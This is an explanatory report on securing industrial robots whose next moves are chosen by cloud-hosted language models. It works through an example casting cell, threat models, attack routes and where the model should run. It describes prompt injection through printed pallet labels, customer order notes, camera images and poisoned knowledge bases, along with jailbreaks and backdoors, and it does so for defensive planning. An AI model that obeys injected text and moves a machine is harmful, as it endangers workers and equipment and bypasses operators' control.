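# Securing industrial robots that take instructions from cloud-hosted language models

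## How a cloud language model comes to command a factory robot

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that welds, paints, packs or moves parts, usually inside a fenced work area called a cell. Traditionally, a specialist writes its program, and the arm repeats it until somebody changes it. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, offer another way to instruct the arm. A person or a production system describes the job in words, and the model turns the description into a program, a choice of routine or a movement. Many of the most capable models run only in the data centres of the companies that sell access to them, so a factory using one sends requests over the internet and acts on the replies. Somebody who can tamper with a request, a reply or the material the model reads may therefore be able to influence a heavy machine.

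Security specialists class factory robots as operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as systems that "detect or cause a direct change" in the physical world.

### The parts of a cell and the Purdue levels

In an invented but ordinary factory cell, a six-axis arm, one with six motorised joints, picks rough castings off a pallet and loads them into a milling machine. Its robot controller, a computer in a cabinet beside the fence, turns programs and commands into joint movements. A separate, certified safety controller stops or limits the arm when somebody opens the gate, regardless of the program. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, coordinates the arm with the mill's door and clamps. The manufacturing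 execution system (MES) is software that sends work orders to the shop floor and records what is made there.

An integrator could have built all of that twenty years ago. Two additions connect it to a language model. The edge server is an on-site computer that builds requests to the model and passes its replies towards the robot. The model service is the language model, which an outside provider runs and the factory reaches over the internet.

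Engineers commonly sort such equipment with the Purdue model, which came from Purdue University in the early 1990s and now has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Mathezer's *The Purdue Model*, written for the training organisation SANS, explains that the model's creators wanted to describe good practice for separating business networks from control networks and did not intend it for security. Security staff kept it because it shows where defences can go. Devices at lower levels have more direct access to the process and fewer protections of their own.

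| Level | Usual contents | In the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| 5: Enterprise networks | Company-wide email, personnel and customer systems | Head-office sales system |
| 4: Business networks | Office computers and file servers at the site | Production planner's computer |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | MES, management servers, databases of process readings | MES, edge server |
| 2: Local supervisory | Operator screens and alarm servers for one line or cell | Touchscreen at the fence |
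| 1: Local controllers | PLCs and other control processors | PLC, robot controller, safety controller |
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Joint motors, gripper, camera, gate switch |

Some of these placements are a matter of judgement. Robot controllers belong at level 1 because they do the same kind of work as a PLC, and an edge server dedicated to one cell could equally be placed at level 2.

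The table has no row for the model service, which lies outside the company, beyond level 5. Yet the service's replies determine what a level 1 device does next. Mathezer advises making the internet inaccessible below level 4 and separating levels 3 and 4 with a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network through which all traffic must pass. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the US and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) likewise describe language models as typically a tool for levels 4 and 5.

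People have long disagreed about whether the Purdue model still fits factories with cloud connections. Mathezer recounts a 2019 conference debate in which Brad Hegrat argued that the model was dead because office and factory networks had merged. Joel Langill conceded that it was probably dead as a network architecture, but he defended layering systems by function. The example cell somewhat supports Langill, because it isn't obvious how far down the cloud language model reaches until the parts are arranged in layers.

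### Three distances between the model and the motors

Products that join language models to robots differ most in what stands between the model's output and the motors.

A language model is furthest from the robot when it drafts work for an engineer. *iiQWorks.Copilot*, from the German robot maker KUKA, is an add-on to the company's simulation software. The engineer types a request for robots, conveyors or fences, and the add-on places them in a virtual cell. The program runs on the engineer's computer, and the language model runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Democratizing robotics* (2025) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither the program nor the model runs on the robot controller, which KUKA presents as an advantage because the engineer can check and correct the output before deploying it.

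KUKA wants to generate complete robot programs as well as layouts. *The biggest advantage is the time savings* (Götz, 2025) quotes Christian Schletter, who works on offline programming at KUKA, as saying that a single sentence about palletising boxes should eventually yield a complete program within minutes. After validation in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the cell, the program would go directly to the robot controller. The tool is still new, and MTDCNC's *KUKA Launches AI-Assisted Simulation Field Test* (2026) describes early access for selected users in March 2026. ABB, a competitor, offers a more modest assistant that answers users' questions from its manuals. In all these cases a person stands between the model and the machine, but how much protection that gives depends on what the person can still judge. Schletter counts it as a benefit that programmers no longer need to deal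 with the finer details of KUKA's programming language, though those details are also where a bad line would show.

A planner works during production, with no engineer reading each output. In May 2026 the Japanese robot maker FANUC announced an agent built with Gemini Enterprise, a generative AI service from Google Cloud (FANUC, 2026), so the model runs in the cloud. According to FANUC's *Initiatives with Google*, the agent takes spoken or typed instructions, combines them with camera images and directs several robots at once. Seisanzai Japan's *FANUC announces partnership with Google* (2026) describes a demonstration at the company's exhibition that month, in which Gemini interpreted a handwritten order form and a robot prepared the parts. FANUC also reports shipping more than 1,000 robots for "physical AI" uses, but it counts from an exhibition in December 2025, months before it announced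 the Google partnership, so the figure is weak evidence of how many robots a cloud model directs.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the robot most directly, because it takes in images and instructions and outputs the movements themselves. One example, from July 2026, is Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which takes text, images and the robot's own joint readings and outputs robot actions as numbers. It runs on the robot and is available only to selected testers. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the local version exists because many robots have to work without network delay or without any internet connection. The same release includes a separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which breaks a task lasting several minutes into steps and leaves the movements to a VLA. One robot can therefore use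 a planner in the cloud and a VLA on board.

A VLA can run remotely too. Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot models, tests its VLA on real robots while the model runs on rented processors in a data centre. Modal (2026), the cloud host, reports that the network adds 10 to 15 milliseconds of delay. VLAs have also reached paying customers. Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026) describes one in live use by customers of the warehouse-robot company Nomagic. Skild AI's *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026) announced a comparable end-to-end model for two-armed assembly on a Foxconn production line, but did not state where the model would run. NVIDIA has since described that deployment as under way.

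Moving the model onto the robot removes the internet link from the control loop, but the model still bypasses the tested routines that a planner has to use. A corrupted decision therefore passes through fewer checks before the robot moves. For this reason, Google DeepMind recommends adding layers above and below its VLA: a reasoning model above, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms and conventional controllers for collision-free motion below.

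### One work order, step by step

The example cell uses a planner. Its cloud model chooses among 12 approved skills, which are pre-written, tested robot routines that the model may call by name with parameters such as a pallet position. It makes about 400 of these choices in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds on average. A cloud connection is practical at that rate because a delay of a second or two has almost no effect. The same delay would be unworkable for a VLA that has to produce new motor commands several times a second.

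Suppose the order is for 40 pump housings.

1. A production planner enters the order in the MES, with the part number, the quantity, the milling program and a free-text note copied from the customer's email.
2. The MES releases the order to the cell, and the edge server reads it over the plant network.
3. The PLC signals that the mill is empty and its door open. The camera photographs the pallet.
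4. The edge server assembles a request from its standing instructions, the list of 12 skills, the order with its note, the photograph and the state of the cell. It sends the request over the internet to the model service.
5. The model replies with one skill and its parameters: load the casting at pallet position 7 into the left-hand fixture.
6. A command checker, ordinary software that accepts or rejects each proposed command by fixed rules, examines the reply. The edge server then calls the matching routine on the robot controller.
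7. The robot controller works out the path and drives the joints. The PLC closes the clamps and, once the arm is clear, the door. The safety controller watches the gate the whole time and takes no orders from the model.
8. The robot controller reports that the routine has finished. The edge server passes the result to the MES, which records one casting loaded, and the updated state of the cell goes into the next request.

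*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides robots of this kind into planning (step 5 in the cell), translation (step 6), execution (step 7) and a feedback loop (step 8). All the model's information about the cell comes from step 4, and two of the items there, the customer's note and whatever the camera captures, originate with people outside the factory.

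The model never sends joint angles, which limits the damage it can do. But a tested skill is safe only in the circumstances its programmer had in mind. Huang and colleagues give the example of a command to move forward, which is harmless in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. In the cell, a similar mistake would be loading a casting into a fixture that already holds one. Underhill (2026), writing about humanoid robots in *OT Security*, describes the same danger of a robot behaving exactly as designed in the wrong context.

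### Prompt injection and command spoofing

An attacker who wants the arm to do something else can go after the decision or after the command.

An attacker can change the model's decision through prompt injection, which is text, images or data that a model reads as input and wrongly follows as instructions. The injection is indirect when it arrives through material the model consults rather than in a message the attacker types to the model. For example, a label on the pallet might carry a printed instruction to put the castings aside for inspection. The camera photographs the label along with the castings, and the model follows the instruction and picks the skill that moves a casting to the inspection table. This hurts nobody and delays the shift by a few minutes, but it lets an outsider direct the robot with a printed label.

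FANUC's handwriting demonstration suggests why this is hard to rule out. The model is supposed to act on handwritten text, so it would have to follow the list of parts and ignore any other sentence on the same sheet, although both reach it as handwriting in one image. Huang and colleagues list two further kinds of attack on the model: jailbreaking, which uses prompts to get around its safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase or object. Nobody chats with the model in the example cell, so an attacker would more naturally use the order note or the photograph.

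Command spoofing means sending or altering a command so that the robot accepts it as coming from a legitimate source. It doesn't change the model's decision. For example, someone with a laptop on the plant network could impersonate the edge server and send the robot controller a correctly formed call to return to the home position. The arm would return home even if the model had requested the next casting or issued no command. Older industrial equipment is vulnerable to this because its designers assumed an isolated network and left out protections such as encryption. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) warns that once such equipment joins an ordinary network, intruders can intercept commands or manipulate the control logic.

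The two attacks leave different traces and call for different defences. In the pallet label attack, every message is genuine. The real edge server sent the request, the real model service answered, and encryption protected both, so a more secure connection would not have prevented the attack. After the forged homing call, the model's record shows nothing wrong, but the robot controller has carried out a command that matches no reply. A model better at rejecting malicious instructions would not have prevented that. A man-in-the-middle attacker, who sits between two systems and changes their messages, can carry out both kinds of attack. Altering the reply at step 5 is spoofing because it replaces the model's decision, while adding an instruction to the order note at step 4 is prompt injection over the network because it corrupts the decision itself.

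### The record of real attacks

As of September 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented an attack on a production robot through a cloud language model. Researchers have made such attacks work in experiments, mostly on mobile, household and laboratory robots.

The closest real incidents involved no language model. Chigullapally and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a worm that manipulated the PLCs of uranium-enrichment centrifuges until machines broke, and Triton, malware aimed at industrial safety systems. Both show that some attackers want to reach level 1 equipment and are able to. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs used by water utilities and other industries. In those tests, Claude assisted the attacker and did not plan a robot's actions. Computer Weekly's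 *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels behind AI-driven machines.

The apparent absence of reported attacks offers little reassurance. The product above that most resembles the example cell was an exhibition demonstration in May 2026, so attackers have had few targets. Manufacturers also have little reason to publicise a stoppage. A successful prompt injection could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error, because the log would show a legitimate request, a legitimate reply and a casting on the wrong table.

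## Mapping the connections and ranking the harm

A forged homing call and a printed pallet label reach the arm by different routes, and a working cell has many others. Security engineers find them through threat modelling, a structured way of listing what could go wrong with a system, ideally while it is still easy to change. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes threat modelling as a shift from asking how a product should work to asking how somebody might abuse it.

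Analysts usually start with a data flow diagram. It shows the programs and devices that handle data, the places that store it, and the outside people and services that send or receive it, with an arrow for every flow. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, which separate areas that warrant different levels of trust, such as the plant network and the public internet. Analysts pay most attention to data that crosses these boundaries, because its sender and contents often need to be verified.

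At each one they ask about six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE.

| Threat | Meaning | In the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A laptop poses as the edge server and calls a skill |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Somebody alters the pallet position in the model's reply |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A planner denies entering the order that ruined a batch |
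| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | An outsider reads the photographs sent to the model service |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | A flood of traffic cuts the internet link, and the arm waits |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | A view-only login lets somebody edit the skills |

Microsoft recommends the list to beginners but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker, which includes challenging the design's assumptions. One such assumption, it says, is that cloud services are inherently trustworthy. A factory that lets a model service choose the arm's next move comes close to assuming this.

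Prompt injection fits the six categories poorly. Analysts usually classify it as tampering, but a customer who puts malicious instructions in an order note has changed only text that he was allowed to write.

### Six crossings around a mobile robot

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, applied STRIDE to a robot arrangement much like the example cell's. An operator gives a task in ordinary language to an edge server, which consults a cloud model and sends commands to a wheeled or tracked ground robot. The authors drew one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. They left everything else outside, including the model, and assumed that its output is never inherently safe or correct. Data crosses the boundaries in six places:

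1. **Operator and edge server.** Tasks go in and status reports come out. A hostile instruction uses the same free-text channel as a legitimate one. Somebody who alters the status reports can hide unsafe behaviour from the operator.
2. **Edge server and cloud model.** The outgoing request gathers the task, the scene, the history and the safety rules into one package, which the provider may keep. The incoming plan is, in the authors' view, the most consequential flow in the system. An attacker could change it on the way or redirect the edge server to a fake model service. A malformed reply might even run code on the edge server.
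3. **External camera and edge server.** An attacker could substitute the video, place a pattern that makes the vision software misidentify a person or barrier, or put written instructions in view.
4. **Outside information services.** The edge server can query a map or database itself, or the cloud model can do so while it prepares its answer. The edge server can't see the model's queries.
5. **Edge server and robot.** On this wireless link an attacker could alter a command, or record a valid one and replay it when it is no longer safe. Jamming the link could leave a robot without a fail-safe repeating its last action.
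6. **Robot and surroundings.** Deceptive signs, false satellite signals or sound at the right frequency can mislead the robot's sensors.

Repudiation is possible at all six because no component in the modelled system keeps tamper-evident logs.

Nagaraja and colleagues also sorted the threats by the field that studies them: conventional cyber attacks, attacks on machine vision, and conversational attacks such as prompt injection. All three can affect the same connection. On the wireless link, for instance, an attacker might intercept commands or falsify sensor readings, and hostile text in the robot's camera view travels to the model over the same link. A company that assigns networks, vision and the language model to separate teams could easily miss such a combination.

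### Three chains from input to movement

The study then follows three attacks from their entry point to an unsafe movement.

In the direct injection chain, a malicious operator, or somebody using an operator's account, submits a crafted instruction. The edge server checks its form and combines it with the stored history, the safety rules and a description of the scene. If the instruction overrides the rules, the model returns an unsafe plan, and the edge server matches each step to a skill and sends it to the robot. The system lacks what the paper calls a semantic firewall, a component that judges independently whether the plan is safe. Safety therefore depends entirely on the model's training, which the attacker is trying to defeat. The attack must still deliver the instruction, obtain an unsafe plan and get past any existing checks, so reliably blocking any one of these steps stops it.

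Visual injection starts with text or a specially made image in front of the external camera. Vision software turns the picture into a description, which is added to the request, and the model follows the words in it as an instruction. The paper calls this weakness cross-modal translation, because input that crosses one boundary as an image crosses another as language. A misleading picture could make an older robot's software misidentify an object, but in this system it can rewrite the whole plan.

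The last chain runs through a tool that the provider calls. While planning, the model queries an outside knowledge base where an attacker has planted a claim that obstacle avoidance no longer applies in a certain zone, and it builds this claim into its plan. The lookup happens inside the provider's systems, so the edge server has no record of it. This weakness is an unmediated boundary crossing, meaning that outside data can enter the plan without the robot's owner being able to see or filter it.

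Any of the three can outlast a single request. If the edge server saves the hostile text in its session memory, it will include that text in later requests with no further effort from the attacker.

Nagaraja and colleagues did their analysis on paper and left testing on a physical robot for later. For the direct injection chain, they cite experiments in which a robot carried out the harmful action, but for the other two chains they cite only attacks on language models and the surrounding software that didn't extend to a robot. The semantic firewall is missing partly because their diagram includes an edge server that checks only the form of a plan. The example cell has a command checker, which at least partly addresses that weakness.

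The study's scope matters more for a factory. It covers one mobile robot in an uncontrolled environment and excludes compromised model suppliers, poisoned training data and attackers who already hold privileged access, such as a thief with a maintenance contractor's password.

### Redrawing the map for the casting cell

Several of the study's crossings change when the robot is an arm bolted to a factory floor. The example cell takes its tasks from the MES, so direct injection becomes indirect injection through the customer's note. The factory owns the camera and connects it by cable, which makes the video harder to replace, but the camera still photographs any labels a supplier puts on a pallet. The robot is also connected by cable instead of wirelessly, so jamming no longer applies, although other machines share the plant network. False satellite signals are irrelevant. The edge server already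 supplies everything the model needs, so the provider's tools matter only if somebody enables web or document search. The third chain therefore depends on that setting in the provider's account.

A factory also has connections that the study's robot lacks.

The MES passes on the order and names the milling program, so a false entry can be harmful even if the model makes every choice correctly. The PLC reports when the mill is empty and its door is open. If it reports this while the door is closed, the model's sensible decision to load the next casting sends the arm into the door.

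The robot maker or integrator uses the vendor's remote access to diagnose faults and change programs from its own offices. The factory's engineers write the robot routines and the PLC's logic on the engineering workstation, which also holds the master copies of the 12 skills. Neither route passes through the language model or the command checker. If an attacker rewrites the routine behind the "load casting" skill, the arm will make the attacker's movement even if the model chooses correctly and the checker approves the call.

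Moulard, Hortala and colleagues (2019) covered these engineering routes before language models planned robot tasks. Their *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* analyses a modular six-axis industrial arm doing pick-and-place work with ROS 2, a widely used open-source robot framework. Their map includes the manufacturer's development network and the cloud server that distributes its updates. They warn that an attacker who compromises a developer's workstation could plant a flaw in software that the manufacturer then installs on the robot. Together, their map and the one by Nagaraja and colleagues cover most of the casting cell.

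Diagramming a whole plant takes time. UK NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, written with partners in the United States, Germany and elsewhere, suggests starting with systems whose failure would do the most damage, those with many outside connections, and third-party links that can change a configuration or control the process directly. The casting cell has both kinds of third-party link, because the vendor can change its configuration and the model service helps control its process. UK NCSC adds that the finished record is valuable to an attacker, and that leaked details stay useful for years because factory equipment lasts so long.

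### Eight ways into the cell

Microsoft asks that a written description of a threat include who the attacker is, what they need beforehand, what they do and what happens as a result. The table adapts this format to the casting cell. It assumes that the command checker misses the problem, in order to show what depends on the checker.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | What the robot could do | Worst plausible result |
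|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's note in the work order | An order that the planner accepts | Run an approved skill at the wrong moment or with the wrong parameters | Damaged fixture, spoiled parts |
| Label in the camera's view | A chance to label goods bound for the factory | The same | Damaged fixture, castings on the wrong table |
| MES account | A stolen password | Load castings for the wrong milling program | Broken milling tool, spoiled batch |
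| Internet link to the model service | A place on the route and a way around the encryption, or enough traffic to block the link | Run a skill that the model did not choose, or stand idle | Damaged fixture, stopped line, leaked orders and photographs |
| Model service | Control of the provider's systems or of the model's training | Run the wrong skills in every cell that uses the model | Damaged tools and stopped lines at several sites |
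| Plant network around the cell | A device on the network and controllers that accept unauthenticated commands | Obey a forged call, or act on a false signal that the mill door is open | Arm strikes the mill, damaging both |
| Vendor's remote access | A stolen login or an unpatched flaw in the access system | Run altered programs, or stand idle while ransomware locks the cell's computers | Line stopped for weeks; injury if the attacker also changes the safety settings |
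| Engineering workstation | A foothold on the office network or an infected laptop | Run rewritten versions of the 12 skills | Leaked process data; injury on the same condition |

The edge server has no row of its own because an attacker would reach it through one of these routes, most easily the vendor's access or the plant network. From there, the attacker could call skills without going through the model.

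Injury appears only in the last two rows because an attacker who wanted to hurt somebody would normally also have to defeat the safety controller. Some attackers have tried this, using the Triton malware. The engineering routes are the most likely way to reach the safety settings.

The rows also differ in how much the attacker must know. Huang and colleagues distinguish a black-box attacker, who knows nothing about the system's internals, from a gray-box attacker, who may know which model it uses and how the model plans tasks but has no access to the motor controllers or hardware safety filters. A stranger can write a label but has to guess what the arm can do, whereas a former employee of the integrator might remember the skill names and word the label to match. The survey describes the gray-box attacker as both realistic and dangerous.

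### Ranking two of the entries

One common way to rank threats is to add up scores. Moulard and colleagues used DREAD, which gives each threat 1 to 3 points in each of five categories: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Listening in on a robot's internal messages scored 14 out of 15 and impersonating one of its components scored 10, although they rated impersonation as more damaging. The totals hid which threat would do more damage, which is what a factory would most want to know, so it is better to judge likelihood and severity separately.

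The pallet label is a risk only because of the language model, unlike the vendor's remote access, which was a risk long before language models.

Evidence about the likelihood of a remote-access attack comes mainly from Dragos, an industrial security company. According to Dragos' *Why Is Manufacturing the Most Targeted Sector for OT Cyber Attacks?*, ransomware affected more than 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, over two-thirds of them manufacturers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* gives the 2024 figure as 1,693 and lists remote-access portals and virtualisation services, including vendor tunnels, as the most common ways in. In a briefing for manufacturers, Dragos (2026) reports that 73% of its incident cases involved exploited or reused access to VPNs or jump hosts, the gateways for remote workers and contractors.

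Dragos sells protection against such attacks, and its cases come from organisations that called for help. The 73% describes how intruders got in and does not measure the chance that a particular factory will have an intruder. But the attack is common and profitable, so "likely" is a fair rating over the life of a cell.

Ransomware can also do severe harm. Dragos found that it can stop production without touching a PLC, by encrypting the servers that run operator screens and engineering software. Recovery took one to three weeks, or 5 to 15 lost shifts for a cell that works one shift on weekdays. Other intruders steal information and leave production running. A group Dragos calls AZURITE took alarm data, configuration files and operator credentials from engineering workstations, and another, VOLTZITE, was studying what makes processes stop, according to Dragos' *Launched*. Such knowledge would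 help someone plan a more damaging attack later.

The likelihood of the label attack is harder to rate. It costs almost nothing and needs no break-in, but it is hard to see who would profit. A competitor or an angry supplier might want to disrupt the cell, but a ransomware gang has easier ways to earn money. The attack seems unlikely at present, though confidence in this rating is low because, with so few targets, the lack of reported attacks on production robots is weak evidence. The severity is low to moderate, because a wrongly chosen skill can delay a shift or break a fixture but can't change the arm's tested speeds or open the gate.

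Remote access therefore ranks first in both likelihood and severity, and would stay first however the two were weighted. The gap could narrow if engineers gave the model more powerful skills or let people work beside the arm without a fence, because a successful label attack could then do far more harm.

### Does the weakness lie in the model or the machine?

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, survey attacks and failures in AI systems that act through a physical body, such as robots and self-driving cars. Their title asks whether the trouble comes from language models, from the older flaws of computer-controlled machinery, or from something else. They answer that neither of the first two explains enough. Many failures, they argue, come from mismatches between what the system decides and what then happens physically, for four reasons:

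- A decision can match the instruction perfectly and still be physically unsafe.
- The same action can have very different results in different physical states.
- Small errors grow as they pass between perception, decision and action.
- Steps that are safe one at a time can add up to something unsafe.

The casting cell avoids much of the first problem. In one of the survey's examples, a robot is told to grasp a fragile glass quickly, and grasping it at that speed makes it slip or break. The cell's model can't cause that failure, because engineers fixed the speed and grip of each skill in advance.

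Dependence on physical state is a real danger, since a robot could load a fixture that is already full. But Ma and colleagues overstate the problem for a fenced cell when they call checks made before execution "fundamentally insufficient". The mill door and the clamps are each open or closed, and the fixture is full or empty, so an engineer can list which of the eight combinations allow loading. A kitchen or a street has too many possible states for such a list. Even in the cell, the check would miss a casting that sits crookedly in the fixture, because none of the three facts describes its position.

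Errors can spread from one system to another. Suppose the gripper drops a casting but the routine still reports that it has finished. The MES records the casting as loaded, the next request to the model lists the fixture as full, and the model reasons correctly from false information. Problems can also build up over several commands that each look acceptable. If the inspection table has room for six castings, a rule that checks each command separately would allow a seventh, which would land on top of the others.

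In each of these cases, something can break even when the model, the checker and the safety controller all work as designed, which supports the survey's answer. That answer fits the worst rows of the table less well. Stolen vendor logins, infected engineering workstations and controllers that obey unauthenticated commands are all old problems in industrial security, and Ma and colleagues themselves describe the last as widespread. Much of their evidence for mismatches comes from household tasks, vehicles and laboratory manipulators, whose surroundings vary far more than those of a fenced robot. In the casting cell, the older flaws account for the most serious harm, and the mismatches mainly explain how a wrong choice by the model could break a fixture.

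## Choosing what the model may command, where it runs and what happens when it fails

The damage a wrong choice can do depends on which choices the factory leaves to the model. The casting cell's model only picks from 12 tested skills, but the engineers who built the cell could have given the model less authority or much more. They also had to decide where the model should run and what the arm should do when no answer arrives.

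### A scale of authority

A language model's authority over a robot can grow in five steps. Each step makes the model more useful and makes a corrupted reply more dangerous.

| Step | In the casting cell, the model would | What the factory gains | What a corrupted reply could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Answer a technician's question about a fault code | Less time spent searching manuals | Mislead the technician |
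| Draft for approval | Write a loading sequence for a person to approve | Less programming time | Cause any fault that the reviewer misses |
| Choose among skills | Pick the next skill, and a pallet position and fixture from short lists | A cell that adapts to each pallet without waiting for a person | Run a tested skill at the wrong moment |
| Set parameters | Also choose numbers such as speed and grip force | Parts that nobody has set up in advance | Crush or drop a casting, or hit the fixture too fast |
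| Command motion | Produce the movements themselves | Tasks for which no skill exists | Make any movement that the robot and safety controllers allow |

Giving advice is the least risky use of a language model, though the risk depends on who is asking. ABB hopes its assistant, which bases its answers on manuals, will reach small businesses that have lacked the expertise to use robots. Because they lack that expertise, these customers benefit most from quick answers but are also the least likely to notice when an answer is wrong.

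The casting cell is on the third step. Its model fills in parameters only from short lists, which keeps testing manageable. If the pallet holds 20 castings and the mill has two fixtures, the "load casting" skill has 40 possible calls, and an engineer could try them all in 48 minutes at the cell's normal pace of 72 seconds each. If the model could also choose any whole-number speed from 50 to 250 millimetres per second and any whole-number grip force from 20 to 120 newtons, there would be 812,040 possible calls, and trying them all would take nearly two years without a break. Engineers would have to test the extremes and rely on the fixed limits for everything in between.

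Letting the model command motion removes even that structure. At only ten commands a second, a six-jointed arm needs 4,320 numbers in 72 seconds, whereas the planner's reply contains one skill and two parameters. Commanding motion is attractive because some work is very hard to write skills for. Daws (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids*, describes a vision-language-action model from November 2026 that is meant to help robots handle everyday tools and delicate, flexible objects. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that result from a real car factory. The same rate in the casting cell would mean 16 failures in a shift of 400 choices, although humanoids do different work and a failed grasp matters little if the robot can try again. The success rate also measures only ordinary mistakes, not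 how the robot would behave if somebody were trying to mislead it.

### Official caution and the case for live use

On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published the most direct official advice on these choices, jointly with the NSA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary and written for operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams and wastewater plants. Its four principles are that operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a given use in operational technology (OT) makes sense, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

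The agencies sort uses of AI by Purdue level. They place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3, where one might forecast a fault from sensor readings. They place language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the OT network. At level 3 they also list AI that gives recommendations to operators. These uses of language models correspond roughly to advising and drafting. The agencies are describing typical practice, so a language model that picks skills for a level 1 controller breaks no rule, but it goes well beyond their examples.

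The agencies are firmest about safety, by which they mean preventing physical harm. Because language models can give plausible but false answers, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices.

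Robot makers' case for live use depends largely on doing without that person. FANUC presents its Gemini agent as a way to run conventional robots and collaborative robots, which can share a workspace with people, as a single cell. Without the agent, an engineer would have to program each robot, coordinate them all, and repeat the work when the products change. The benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is an exhibition demonstration, which can't show how often the agent would go wrong over a year of shifts. FANUC also mentions the "robust security" of Gemini Enterprise, which may well protect the customer's data but wouldn't necessarily stop the model from following instructions printed on a label.

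The casting cell follows the agencies' advice on safety decisions as long as the safety controller alone protects people from the arm. Engineers could unintentionally depart from that advice by taking down the fence and relying on the model to spot people in the photographs. A wrong answer could then injure somebody. An agent that directs both kinds of robot would also make a safety decision if it chose which of them should work beside a person.

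The cell departs from the advice on human approval, because nobody approves the model's choices. Requiring approval for each one would interrupt somebody 400 times a shift. At ten seconds each, that is only 67 minutes of work, but the interruptions would come 72 seconds apart, so the person could do little else. Nearly all the choices would also be correct, and somebody who has just approved 300 correct ones will probably not look closely at the next.

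Approval works better when it is rare. The engineers could let nine of the skills run unattended and require a button press for the other three, such as clearing a jammed casting or restarting after a fault. They could also have the model propose a whole loading sequence for each order. An order for 40 housings takes 80 commands if each housing is loaded and unloaded once. With five such orders in a shift, a person would approve five sequences instead of 400 commands. But a sequence written in advance can't adapt to an upside-down casting, so the cell would then have to request a new sequence.

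The agencies also ask whether an established technology would do the job. For 40 identical housings in a regular grid, it would, because an ordinary program can take the next pallet position each time, as factory robots have done for decades. The model is useful when pallets hold mixed parts or orders carry special requests. If that applied to one in ten of the 400 choices in a shift, a fixed program could handle 360 and the model would receive 40 requests, few enough for a person to approve. Consulting the model for all 400 makes sense only where mixed pallets are normal. A shop that machines the same part all month has little reason to connect a language model to the arm.

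### Cloud, site or robot

The factory could also run a model on its own premises. This would usually be an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run it. Or the factory could buy a robot with a model on board.

| | Cloud model | On-site model | Model on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Includes the strongest models | Depends on which models the factory can obtain and the server it buys | Depends on what fits on the robot's computer |
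| Latency | Often a second or two for a planner, but variable | Steadier, though a small server may compute slowly | No network delay, which suits motion control |
| Data exposure | Every request leaves the site | Requests stay on site | Data stays on the robot unless its maker collects it |
| Patching | The provider patches when it chooses | The factory's own staff patch | The maker issues updates, and the factory stops the robot to install them |
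| Who could tamper | The provider's staff, or an intruder in its systems or the factory's account | The factory's administrators, or an intruder on the plant network | The maker's staff, or anybody with maintenance access |

Capability matters less here than it would for a robot with open-ended tasks, because the model only has to choose among 12 skills. Engineers can test whether a smaller model is good enough by replaying a month of recorded requests, about 8,800 if the cell works 22 shifts, and comparing its choices with the large model's. The disagreements deserve the most attention. A small model that matches the large one 99% of the time still differs on four choices a shift, and those probably involve the unusual pallets the factory wanted a model to handle.

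Moving a model closer to the machine reduces network delay but not the time the model takes to compute. Chigullapally and colleagues give the example of an inspection model that processes images more slowly than the production line moves, so some products go unchecked. The casting cell is not under this time pressure.

The strongest reason to keep the model on site is data exposure. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators not to share sensitive data with externally hosted models, and are especially concerned about engineering information such as logic diagrams and descriptions of operating sequences. The edge server sends this kind of information with every request, in its standing instructions and list of skills. The orders and photographs are commercially sensitive, because an outsider could work out from a month of requests how much the factory produces and for whom.

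A contract can forbid the provider to train on this material. This matters because, as the agencies point out, a model may retain traces of its training data long after the readings have lost their value. They also warn that a foreign provider may have to obey its own government. The factory can't easily verify what happens in somebody else's data centre, so sending less data is more dependable than relying on a contract. The edge server should push data out without giving the provider a way in. Before sending anything, it can remove the customer's name, replace the part number with a code and crop the photograph to the pallet, since the model needs none of those details to choose a pallet position. The customer's note is harder to leave out because handling special requests is part of the reason for having a model.

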